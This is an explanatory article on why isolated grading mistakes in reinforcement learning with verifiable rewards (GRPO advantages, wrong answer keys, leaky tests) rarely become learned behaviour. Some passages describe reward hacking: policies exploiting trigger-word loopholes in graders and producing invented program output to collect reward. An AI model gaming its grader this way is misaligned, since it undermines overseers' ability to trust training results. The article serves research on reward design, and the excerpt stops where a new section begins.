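# Why isolated grading mistakes in reinforcement learning rarely become learned behavior

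## Grading mistakes and the claim about them

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and shifts toward whatever scored well. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use this method to improve work that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer, programs that have to pass tests, and database queries. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the term first appeared with a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek then made the approach popular with its R1 model.

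Automatic grading is appealing largely because no person has to read the answers, but the programs that score them make mistakes. The stored answer to a problem may be wrong, or the tests for a programming task may accept a bad program. A mistake confined to a single problem rarely teaches the model a bad habit or a tendency to cheat, although it causes other problems.

### Training against a grader

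The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, gives each possible response to a problem some probability. For each training problem, it samples a group of responses, often eight or sixteen, which differ because the sampling is random. A grader, which many papers call a verifier, then gives each response a reward, nearly always 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In mathematics, the grader extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored reference answer. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests.

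The rewards do not go into training raw. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, first measures each reward against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of response i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and A_i is the advantage. Suppose two responses out of eight earn a 1 and the other six earn a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each rewarded response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable the next time the problem comes up, and those with a negative advantage less probable. The adjustment is larger when the advantage is further from zero, up to a limit that most versions of the algorithm impose on a single step.

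Rewards change the policy only when they differ within the group. If all eight responses earn 0, or all eight earn 1, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect in that round. This happens often. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on software-repair tasks for *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* and found differing rewards in only 2,365 of 3,840 groups.

The formula does not account for whether a reward was deserved. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this gap explicit by comparing the actual grader with a hypothetical perfect one, whose reward is the true reward. Training follows the actual grader, even when it is wrong.

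### Three mistakes, and how common they are

A grader's reward can differ from the true reward in two ways. The grader can reward a wrong response, which is a false positive, or fail to reward a right one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of right responses that it does not.

A wrong answer key makes a grader both reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of how well language models reason about statistics, includes a high-school exam whose key for question 6 was (d), "neither type of inference", when the correct answer was (a), population inference. The exam was used only to test models, but if the same key were used in training, every response that chose (a) would go unrewarded and every response that chose (d) would be rewarded.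 How much this matters depends partly on whether the policy ever produces the keyed answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this criterion to distinguish active from inactive wrong labels.

In code, grading mistakes more often come from gaps in the tests. Zhang and colleagues audited a collection of tasks that included one from pandas, a Python library for handling data. A model's patch for that task passed every test even though it ignored an argument called `into=`. None of the tests used the argument in a way that would have exposed the fault, but a script written for that purpose did.

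Parsing slips are the third kind. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) describes a response that works through 50 and 100 before reaching the correct answer, 150. The grader reads one of the earlier values and marks the response wrong. Unlike the other two examples, this one is not clearly isolated, because the rule that reads the wrong number runs on every problem. It is isolated only if hardly any other response puts intermediate values where the rule looks. Many parsing faults are clearly not isolated. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports that a common answer checker accepts an expression but rejects the same expression followed by a period, which could appear after any answer to any problem. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the failures on answers that the checker ought to handle.

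A single wrong number in an answer key does not show whether the mistake behind it is isolated. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports errors in a collection of clinical calculation problems. One reference answer is wrong because the model that prepared the data apparently mistook a hemoglobin value for an albumin value. Another is wrong because a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of how conscious a patient is, counted one feature twice. The first mistake affected one patient's record, while the script would repeat its mistake wherever that feature came up.

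Grading mistakes are very common in some training sets. One is SWE-Gym, the source of the pandas example, whose tasks come from real GitHub projects. Zhang and colleagues had two language models judge each condition that a fix must meet. For every suspect condition, they had the models write an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55 percent) had a test that rejected a correct fix. Tests also often accepted wrong fixes. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1 percent were wrong, and another 37.3 percent remained undetermined. The main weakness of these figures is that language models decided what counted as a reasonable alternative. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without knowing the verdicts, both agreed with the models on 33. The 55 percent may therefore be too high, but the errors would still be common after a correction of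 that size.

Reference answers can be just as bad. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, manually checked 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset in which a model translates plain questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them, or 62 percent. Other audits found much lower error rates. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 recorded solutions that had entered a coding model's training data because they passed their tests. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes. Repeat reviews by models put the figure between 6.4 and 10.5 percent, and no person labeled any of the cases. The dataset's makers had planted the bugs, which may be easier to test for than bugs that occur naturally.

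Many wrong reference answers in mathematics datasets come from how the problems were collected. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) attributes the noise in NuminaMath, a large problem collection, to the scanning and parsing software used on material from online sources. In a manual inspection of another mathematics dataset, *RREDCoT* (2026) found wrong reference answers for almost all the problems that looked easy but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution. These figures count isolated and shared mistakes together, so none of them is a rate of isolated mistakes.

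### Fixed or redrawn, confined or general

A grading error can be fixed or redrawn. With a fixed error, the grader gives the same response the same wrong verdict every time. A redrawn error occurs at random each time a response is graded, so a response rejected today might pass tomorrow.

Most theory assumes redrawn errors, because they are easy to analyze. If the grader errs at random, a right response earns on average 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong response earns the false positive rate. The gap between the two is

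1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

and as long as that is above zero, right responses out-earn wrong ones on every problem. The signal is weaker but still points the right way, and over many gradings the noise averages out.

Real graders seldom make mistakes at random. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studies MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, where a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests passes it on every attempt. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from an untrained model and found wrong programs that passed the tests on 77 of 250 training exercises. Zhu and Kang object to experiments that flip grades at random because most graders in actual use are deterministic rules.

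The difference between random and repeated grading mistakes is easiest to see when both affect 5 percent of cases. With a thousand problems and eight responses to each, a grader that flips 5 percent of its verdicts at random makes about 400 mistakes in one pass, spread over roughly a third of the problems. On the next pass it makes about 400 different ones. Because right and wrong responses are each misgraded 5 percent of the time, the gap between their average rewards is 0.9 on every problem. If the grader instead judges perfectly but 5 percent of the problems have wrong answer keys, the gap is 1 on 950 problems. On the other 50, right responses earn nothing and the keyed wrong answer earns 1 on every pass, so averaging can't correct the error.

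Grading errors also differ in how many problems they affect. Some depend on a property of the response, such as a phrase or a format, that makes the grader err on many problems. Such a property is called a trigger. A policy that finds a trigger can reuse it across problems and earn undeserved reward each time, as happened when Egashira and colleagues built graders that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Other errors are confined to one problem. For example, a grader that wrongly rewards the answer (d) on question 6 of the statistics exam still grades (d) correctly on question 7.

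Egashira and colleagues divide errors into random ones and systematic ones, the latter depending on both the problem and the response. By that definition a single wrong key counts as systematic, and so lands in the same box as the word that unlocks every problem. For the question of what a policy learns, the box is too big. Asking both questions separately gives a finer division:

| Error | Same wrong verdict on the same response each time? | Where the error applies |
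|---|---|---|
| Random flip, as in most theory | No, redrawn | Any problem, by chance |
| Loophole, as in most accounts of reward hacking | Yes, fixed | Every problem where the policy can produce the trigger |
| Isolated mistake, such as one wrong key | Yes, fixed | One problem |

Reward hacking occurs when a policy collects reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the task. An isolated grading mistake is reliable, like a loophole, but the policy cannot trigger it at will, so it is not worth adopting as a habit. It also differs from a random flip, so proofs that random noise is harmless do not cover it. The Gupta and Joshi survey reaches a similar conclusion from the evidence. Errors tied to particular inputs, which a policy cannot trigger at will, tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have a bounded effect, while errors that a policy can trigger may stall training or ruin it.

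### The claim

An isolated mistake is a grading error that affects only one problem and shares no learnable feature with the grader's other errors. The claim is that training on such a mistake rarely produces a learned behavior, meaning a change in how the model responds to other problems.

The definition excludes two effects that people might loosely call learning. The first is absorbing one wrong fact about one problem. A policy that comes to answer (d) on question 6 but otherwise responds as before has been damaged, but it hasn't learned a way of responding. The second is lost accuracy and wasted samples. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on tasks that had survived their audit, those models solved 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points more problems on two benchmarks than models trained on the original mixture. Bad grading therefore reduced accuracy, but a lower score is expected from a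 policy that received less useful instruction, so it isn't evidence that the policy learned a new behavior. Such evidence has to come from something new in the responses themselves, such as the invented program output that filled one policy's answers after Egashira and colleagues made "python" the rewarded word.

Some results are borderline. Zhu and Kang trained a model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong, and the model lost accuracy and wrote shorter responses to test problems. A general shortening is a changed way of responding, so it counts by the definition above. However, the wrong answers all came from that same model's own mistakes, so there is little reason to think of them as thousands of unrelated accidents. The claim is about mistakes that are separate from one another, and it is worded with "seldom" because nobody has shown that their effect on other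 problems is exactly zero.

The claim that isolated grading mistakes rarely become learned behavior has two exceptions. A policy can memorize a mistaken answer when it trains on the same problems repeatedly, and mistakes that look separate can share a feature that the policy can learn.

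## What one mistaken grade does on its own problem

Suppose the answer to a training problem is 41 and the policy samples eight responses to it. Six end in 41, one ends in 42, and one ends in some other number. The GRPO formula then gives the following advantages, depending on how the grader scores the eight:

| Grading | Responses that earn a 1 | Advantage of each 41 | Advantage of the 42 | Advantage of the other response |
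|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key, 41 | 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Wrong key that no response matches, such as 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong key, 42 | 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Check that accepts everything | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check that accepts both 41 and 42 | 7 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

### When every response gets the same reward

If the stored key is 57, none of the eight responses matches it, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the policy. The policy receives only the scores of its own attempts, so it can't learn that the key was 57. In supervised training, by contrast, the model learns directly from the stored answer, and, as Yang and colleagues point out, every wrong label affects it.

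The policy still loses the update it would have received with the correct answer key, which would have strengthened six right responses and weakened two wrong ones. The time spent generating the eight responses is also wasted.

A check that accepts everything has the same effect, as when a programming task's tests never run. All eight responses earn a 1, as they would on a problem the policy had mastered, and the two wrong answers go uncorrected.

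However, the policy can still change when the advantages are zero, because many training setups add terms to the objective that keep acting when the rewards are uniform. One is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the model it started from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated its effect with 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. During training on those problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

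Another common term, the entropy bonus, favors more varied output and can raise accuracy even without a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem at a time. When the problem had a wrong label that the model almost never produced, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, still rose from 36 to 54 percent. When the researchers trained on a different problem with only the entropy bonus and no reward, accuracy reached 63.4 percent. An improvement this large therefore doesn't require the policy to have learned anything from the label.

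### When a wrong response earns the reward

With 42 as the answer key, the one response that answers 42 gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven responses, including the six correct ones, get −0.38 each. The update makes 42 more probable and 41 less probable.

The advantage applies to the whole response, including the working that leads to the answer. If the response ending in 42 contains sound algebra and a slip in the last line, the update strengthens both. But the responses ending in 41 probably contain much of the same algebra, and the update weakens those. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact form of the result:

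update = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the average direction the parameters would have to move to make the rewarded responses more probable, s₋ is the same average for the unrewarded responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the formula subtracts one average from the other, whatever the two sides share largely cancels, leaving mostly the features that distinguish the response ending in 42 from the other seven. These include the slip but also incidental features such as wording, since one response isn't enough to tell which of its features led to the reward.

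A check that is too lenient on one problem rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one. Suppose it accepts both 41 and 42, perhaps because someone set the numerical tolerance too wide. The 42 now gets +0.38, the same as each 41, and the one remaining response gets −2.65. Zhang describes the same situation in programming, where wrong programs that pass the tests earn the same reward as correct ones, so the advantages don't distinguish between them.

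The harm depends on what the policy already tends to write. In the example, the six right responses together receive six times the upward push of the single 42, so training still mostly favors the right answer. If six responses had ended in 42 and one in 41, most of the push would have gone to the wrong answer. In the extreme case, which Zhang found in some groups of MBPP programs, none of the accepted responses is right, and the lenient check acts like a wrong answer key that the policy can match.

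The same arithmetic applies when the grader rejects a right answer. If a parsing slip makes it reject one of the six responses that end in 41, five responses earn a reward and three do not. The five get +0.77 each, and the rejected right response gets −1.29, the same as the two wrong ones. Training on the group still pushes the model toward 41 overall, because it makes five of the right responses more likely and only one less likely.

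### Why the lone response gets the largest push

The figure of +2.65 comes from dividing by the standard deviation. When k of G responses earn a reward, the formula for the advantage simplifies to

rewarded responses: +√((G − k) / k)

unrewarded responses: −√(k / (G − k))

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to show how strongly GRPO weights rare successes. When half the responses in a group are rewarded, each rewarded response has an advantage of 1. When only one is rewarded, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, in a group of eight, and √15, or about 3.87, in a group of sixteen. GRPO's clipping hardly changes this, because it limits how far each token's probability can usefully move in one step but does not change the advantage. The paper is about lucky guesses at correct answers, but the calculation is the same for a response that matches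 a wrong answer key.

Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in its derivations. That would lower +2.65 to about +2.47.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the division as a source of bias because it weights problems differently depending on how often the policy succeeds at them. Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm without the division, uses the reward minus the group's mean. If the answer key is 42, the mean is 0.125, so the answer 42 gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125.

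Part of the drop from 2.65 to 0.875 is only a change of scale, which a higher learning rate would undo. It is fairer to compare the lone 42 with a rewarded response in an evenly split group, which has an advantage of 1 after dividing by the standard deviation and 0.5 without that step. The lone 42 counts 2.65 times as much as that response in ordinary GRPO and 1.75 times as much in Dr. GRPO. Subtracting the mean therefore creates some of the imbalance, and the division increases it.

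The update for a group can be small even when one response has a large advantage. In Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier σ is 0.43 with the correct key, 41, and 0.33 with the mistaken key, 42. Without the division, the multiplier is σ squared, which gives 0.19 and 0.11. The mistaken key therefore gives the problem less weight than the correct key would have. The damage comes from the direction of the update and from the fact that its upward half comes from only one response.

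Relying on one response also makes the update erratic. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training for multi-step tasks, proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates disproportionately noisy on problems whose rewards vary little. If the policy produces 42 one time in eight, about a third of its groups of eight will contain no 42, and those groups will have no effect.

### Active and inactive wrong labels

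Let π(ỹ | x) be the probability that the policy answers problem x with the wrong reference label ỹ. Yang and colleagues call the label active if π(ỹ | x) > 0 and inactive if π(ỹ | x) = 0. In the example, 42 is an active wrong label and 57 is meant to be an inactive one.

Taken literally, the definition would make almost every wrong label active, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly any string of text. What matters in training is whether the answer turns up in a finite sample. If the policy gives it with probability q, the chance that at least one of G responses contains it is

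1 − (1 − q)^G

For a group of eight, that probability is 66 percent when q is 1 in 8, 8 percent when q is 1 in 100, and under 1 percent when q is 1 in 1,000. In the last case, the label is inactive for most practical purposes.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their experiments. Suppose 400 problems have wrong labels. They calculated that even if the policy gives each wrong answer half the time, sampling eight responses per problem has only about a 21 percent chance of producing all 400 wrong answers. They therefore created their active labels during training, by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one that the policy had just produced. For inactive labels they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a simpler method, replacing each correct answer with the model's most frequent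 wrong answer to that problem. Both methods make mistakes more active than ordinary typing or scanning errors, since there is no particular reason for such an error to match what the policy tends to write.

Some real errors in answer keys will still match an answer the policy gives, because many mathematics problems have short answers. Wang and colleagues classified the answers in a training set of about 7,400 problems and found that 24 percent were whole numbers between −10 and 10. There are 21 such numbers, so a policy that picked one at random would match a given key in that range about 5 percent of the time, and would match it at least once in about a third of groups of eight attempts. A wrong key of 4 is therefore much more likely to be active than a wrong key with six digits.

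The one-example experiments include a direct comparison of this kind. The problem's true answer was 12.7, although the dataset gave 12.8. The researchers trained the same model with four different labels and recorded its best accuracy on MATH500:

| Label | Did the model learn to match it? | Best accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7, the correct answer | Yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8, the dataset's label | Yes | 74.8% |
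| 4 | Yes | 57.0% |
| 929725 | No | 64.4% |

The model did worse with the wrong label it could match than with the one it could not, which fits the distinction between active and inactive labels. An active wrong label can also be nearly harmless, as with 12.8, presumably because almost the same working leads to 12.8 and 12.7. This was an extreme test, since the single problem made up the whole training set and the model saw it at every step. Even so, all four versions finished well above the model's 36 percent before training.

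### How a label changes category

Whether a label is active depends on the policy as well as the problem, so it can change during training. Wrong labels usually become less active as the policy gets better at the problem. If the chance of 42 falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 100, most groups will no longer contain a 42. Dividing by the standard deviation still enlarges the advantage of a 42 that does appear, but not enough to make up for its rarity. The push toward 42 falls to about a tenth of what it was, according to Bay and Yearick's formula for the average update over many groups.

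Policies also tend to concentrate their probability on fewer answers during training. If this policy concentrates on 41, it stops producing 42 and the label becomes inactive. If enough mistaken rewards make 42 the usual answer, all eight responses will eventually match the key. Every reward is then 1 and the updates stop, but the policy has already learned the wrong answer.

An inactive label can also become active. A policy that at first writes garbled attempts at a hard problem may later settle on a plausible misreading of it, perhaps the same one that produced the wrong key. A few samples taken before training therefore can't reliably classify a label as active or inactive for the whole run. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similar problem in measuring difficulty, where labels based on small numbers of responses are too unstable to classify individual problems as unlearnable.

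### What filtering does to each case

Because uniform groups contribute nothing through their rewards, many training programs discard them. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a widely used version of this filter. The program samples more problems than it needs, drops every group in which the grader marks all responses right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

The filter removes the group whose key is 57 and the group whose check accepts everything. Neither was misleading the policy, so removing them helps by making room in the batch for useful problems. The filter keeps the group whose key is 42 and the group in which both 41 and 42 pass, because the rewards within each group differ. It compares rewards only with one another, so it cannot detect that some are undeserved.

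As a result, mistakes that change the policy take up a larger share of the batch. Bay and Yearick used a Llama model's success rates to estimate that, with eight responses per problem, 44 percent of groups would be uniform in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. If 1 percent of all sampled groups had mixed rewards and rewarded a wrong answer, removing the uniform groups would raise that share to about 1.8 percent. The share of useful groups would rise by the same factor, so the balance between good and bad updates would not change.

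Zhu and Kang tested both the filter and the version without the division on data in which half the labels were wrong. Neither protected the policy significantly better than ordinary GRPO. This result is expected from the case analysis, because the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes and were therefore likely to be active.

Some newer methods may make a wrong key more harmful because they emphasize hard problems. If the policy seldom matches the wrong key, the problem has a low success rate and looks hard. *ReNCE* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a problem only if at least half the responses to it fail. In the eight-response example, this filter would discard the group under the correct key, where two responses fail, but keep it under the key of 42, where seven fail.

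Other methods change the sampling or the advantages. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples more responses for problems with low success rates. If the policy gives the wrong reference answer 1 percent of the time, going from 8 responses to 64 raises the chance of at least one match from 8 to 47 percent. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes enlarging the advantage of rare rewarded responses, which would add to the +2.65 that a lone 42 already gets. There are good reasons to look for rare successes, but these methods depend more than ordinary GRPO on the rewarded responses being correct.

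### One group among thousands

All these effects are small compared with a whole training run. The experiments in *Learning from Hard Prompts* used about 17,000 mathematics problems and ran for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 responses to each problem. That makes 102,400 groups of responses, so the average problem would come up about six times.

In such a run, a problem with a wrong key supplies one of the 512 groups in any step where it appears, and about 6 of the 102,400 groups overall. Some of the six may contain no response that matches the key, and the filter discards those. When exactly one of the sixteen responses in a group matches, its advantage is 3.87, but the group's multiplier is 0.24, about half that of an evenly split group. The other 511 groups in the step update the same parameters according to their own rewards.

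## Why the effect rarely carries over to other problems

All training problems share one set of parameters, so an update on one problem can change the policy's responses to any other. The size of the change depends mainly on what the responses to the two problems have in common.

### From one problem to another

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic GRPO update, before any clipping or KL penalty, as

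Δθ = (η / G) × Σ A_i × g(x, y_i)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and G is the number of responses in the group. The gradient g(x, y_i) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly increases the log-probability of response y_i to problem x. The update is a sum of these gradients, each weighted by its response's advantage.

Now take some response y′ to a different problem x′, with its own gradient g(x′, y′). To first order, meaning for a step so small that the gradients hardly change along the way, the update on x changes the log-probability of y′ by

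Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ (η / G) × Σ A_i × ⟨g(x, y_i), g(x′, y′)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is called the cross-problem coupling between the two responses. It is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. If it is positive, an update that makes y_i more probable on problem x also makes y′ more probable on problem x′.

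A grading mistake changes only the advantages. It can turn an advantage of −1.73 into +2.65, but it doesn't change the inner products, which depend on the policy and on the text of the problems and responses. A mistake therefore can't connect two problems that weren't already connected.

Part of the existing connection also cancels, as shared features do within a group. In the group whose answer key is wrongly 42, suppose y′ has an inner product of 0.03 with the response ending in 42 and 0.02 with each of the others. The sum is about 0.026, all of it from the 0.01 difference between those inner products.

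The effect also depends on the current probability of y′. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how policies narrow to a few strategies during training, gives a version of the formula for probabilities instead of log-probabilities, in which the change is proportional to the response's current probability. For example, doubling the odds of a response raises its probability from 10 percent to about 18 percent, or from one in a million to about two in a million. A mistaken reward can therefore change behavior on another problem only if the policy already has some tendency to respond that way there.

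Suppose the problem asks how many whole numbers lie in a certain range, and the response reached 42 by counting one endpoint too many. The same mistake is easy to make on other counting problems, so rewarding this response probably makes the mistake more likely there too. If the response had instead reached 42 by misreading a digit in the question, few responses to other problems would resemble it in any way that mattered.

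### Adding up a hundred mistakes

One grading mistake has little effect on other problems, but a training set may contain hundreds of mistakes. Their combined effect depends on whether they change the model in the same direction.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a run contains 100 mistaken rewards and each one changes the log-odds of some habit on other problems by 0.01. If all 100 changes favor the habit, its log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. A habit that appeared in 1 percent of responses would then appear in about 2.7 percent.

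If the mistakes are unrelated, each is as likely to discourage the habit as to encourage it. Their total effect then behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps of 0.01, that distance is 0.10, which leaves the habit at about 1.1 percent or 0.9 percent, both equally likely.

In general, m mistakes that push in a shared direction add up in proportion to m, and unrelated mistakes add up in proportion to √m. Between the two extremes, if the average correlation between any two pushes is r, the typical total is

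size of one push × √(m + m(m − 1)r)

With 100 mistakes, a correlation of 0.01 raises the total only from 0.10 to 0.14, while a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 0.33. The effect of correlation grows with the number of mistakes. With 10,000 mistakes, a correlation of 0.01 makes the total about ten times what it would be if the mistakes were unrelated. A weak tendency shared by a few dozen mistakes can therefore be inconsequential but could matter in a very large training set.

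Correctly graded problems push the model partly in a common direction, since sound arithmetic and careful reading help on nearly all of them. If 5 percent of 10,000 problems have isolated grading mistakes and every problem gives a push of size 1, the 500 mistaken pushes add up to only about 22, because they point in unrelated directions. If only a tenth of each correct push lies in the common direction, the other 9,500 problems add up to 950 in that direction. With 100 problems and the same error rate, the totals are about 2.2 and 9.5. A larger training set therefore dilutes isolated mistakes even when the error rate stays the same.

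Some evidence suggests that useful updates point in similar directions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how reinforcement learning changed the weight matrices of eight models under seven algorithms. Keeping only the strongest direction of the total change in each matrix recovered over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. The change along that direction also grew at a nearly constant rate, so the researchers could predict the later course of training from early checkpoints.

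This result is consistent with many small updates adding up, but it is also evidence against the idea that the effects of mistakes are spread evenly over billions of independent directions. If training mostly moves a model along a few directions, a mistake may also move it noticeably along them. Rewarding a wrong answer would then often move the model backward along the direction of improvement. That would lower accuracy, as isolated mistakes certainly do, without teaching the policy a new behavior.

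### The idea's origin in supervised learning

This reasoning comes from research on image classifiers. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the pictures in standard datasets and found that ordinary networks could still learn the training labels perfectly. The random labels had no general pattern to learn, so the networks had memorized them. The same networks generalized well when the labels were real, which left open why they didn't memorize those too.

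The effect rarely carries over partly because networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize the exceptions, as Arpit and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). Chatterjee explained this through gradients in *Coherent Gradients* (2020). Each training step follows the average of the examples' gradients, which is strongest in directions that many of them share. The gradient from a mislabeled picture points mostly in a direction of its own. When Chatterjee limited the influence of outlying gradients, the networks memorized less.

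In reinforcement learning, inactive wrong labels never enter the update, and a popular remedy for active ones stops working. The remedy keeps only the examples with a low loss early in training, which tend to have correct labels because classifiers learn shared patterns first. Yang and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems, half of which had active wrong labels. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 18.1 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for ordinary GRPO and 24.8 percent for the untrained model. In GRPO, the loss is often low only because all the responses earned the same reward, so the method selected problems from which the model could learn nothing. It did not harm accuracy in this way when the wrong labels were inactive.

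### When other problems rescue a mislabeled one

Taken alone, a problem with an active wrong label should get steadily worse. In the example, the mistaken key rejects all six right responses and accepts one of the two wrong ones. The true positive rate is 0 and the false positive rate is 0.5, so the difference is −0.5. In Rad and colleagues' model, a negative difference means that wrong responses gain probability until they take over. But the model follows one problem at a time and leaves out the influence of the others.

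Yang and colleagues add that influence in a theorem about early training. They track how strongly the policy prefers the right answer y* to the wrong label ỹ on a mislabeled problem, using the log-ratio

L = log [π(y* | x) / π(ỹ | x)]

In the example, the policy gives 41 six times as often as 42, so L is log 6, or about 1.79. The theorem is about whether L rises or falls.

Its first assumption is that L starts above zero, so the policy already prefers the right answer to the wrong label. The second is that right answers on correctly labeled problems have positive coupling, on average, with right answers on mislabeled ones. The size of this average coupling is at least γ. Yang and colleagues also assume a small learning rate and ignore clipping. They then take the average drift of L to be

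drift = γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

where ρ is the share of problems with wrong labels, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labeled and mislabeled problems. The first term is the help that mislabeled problems receive from the rest of the training set. The second is the push from the wrong labels. The two are equal when ρ reaches the critical noise share

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

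Below that share, the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong label, even on problems where the grader rewards the wrong label. Above it, the wrong label eventually becomes the more likely answer on those problems. If the advantages are equally large on both kinds of problem, the critical share is one third for a γ of 0.5 and about 9 percent for a γ of 0.1. The tolerable amount of error therefore depends heavily on γ, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

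They did observe what the theorem predicts for early training. They trained a Qwen model on 800 problems, half of them mislabeled, and took its most common sampled answer to each problem as its prediction. The share of correct predictions at first rose past 60 percent on both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled problems, although the two groups diverged as training went on. A natural explanation is that learning from the correctly labeled problems helped the model solve the mislabeled ones. Some of the rise may also have come from learning simpler things that carry over between problems, such as finishing a solution and stating the answer properly.

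The guarantee is weak at realistic group sizes. It holds with high probability only after subtracting an error term proportional to √(log(T/δ) / K), where K is the number of responses per problem, T the number of steps and δ the permitted chance of failure. For eight responses, 100 steps and a 5 percent chance of failure, the square root is about 0.97. With a γ of 0.1, 5 percent wrong labels and advantages of size 1, the drift is only 0.045. If the error term's unstated constant were 1, the error term would fall below the drift only with more than 3,700 responses per problem. The drift formula is therefore more useful for describing the average tendency than for predicting any one run.

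That formula is also an assumption of the theorem, and it seems too pessimistic for isolated mistakes. Its second term grows with the number of wrong labels, as if each one pushed every mislabeled problem toward that problem's wrong answer, but isolated mistakes don't reinforce one another this way. With 1,000 problems, 50 wrong labels, a γ of 0.01 and advantages of size 1, the drift is −0.04, so the wrong labels should win. But if each wrong label affects only its own problem, then in each pass a mislabeled problem receives one push of size 1 toward the wrong answer and 950 pushes averaging 0.01 toward the right one, for a total of 9.5 toward the right answer.

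The experiments give some indirect support to this more favorable accounting. If coupling between problems is no stronger than an update's effect on its own problem, γ is at most 1, and with equal advantages the critical share can't exceed one half. Yet when Yang and colleagues made 70 percent of the labels wrong and active, average accuracy on the six benchmarks was still 35.0 percent, ten points above the untrained model's. It fell below the untrained model's only at 90 percent. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks consist of test problems, whereas the theorem is about mislabeled training problems.

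The assumption that the policy already prefers the right answer matters most on hard problems. Suppose the policy gives the wrong answer, 42, six times as often as the right one, 41, perhaps because the question makes that mistake easy. L then starts at −1.79, and training on other problems has to raise it to 0 before the right answer is as likely as the wrong one. Meanwhile, most responses match the wrong key and earn reward. This can easily happen when the policy misreads a question in the same way as the person who wrote the key.

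A grading mistake does more harm if the policy never gives the right answer, because only the wrong answer can then earn a reward on that problem. Yang and colleagues exclude such problems from their theorem. In Rad and colleagues' model, a response with zero probability stays at zero because the rewards have nothing to strengthen. In a real language model, training on other problems may eventually lead the model to give the right answer.

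### What varied training favors

The gradient argument compares individual responses. Several papers from late 2026 instead measure which habits become more common during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same total amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, where an environment is a kind of task together with its grader.

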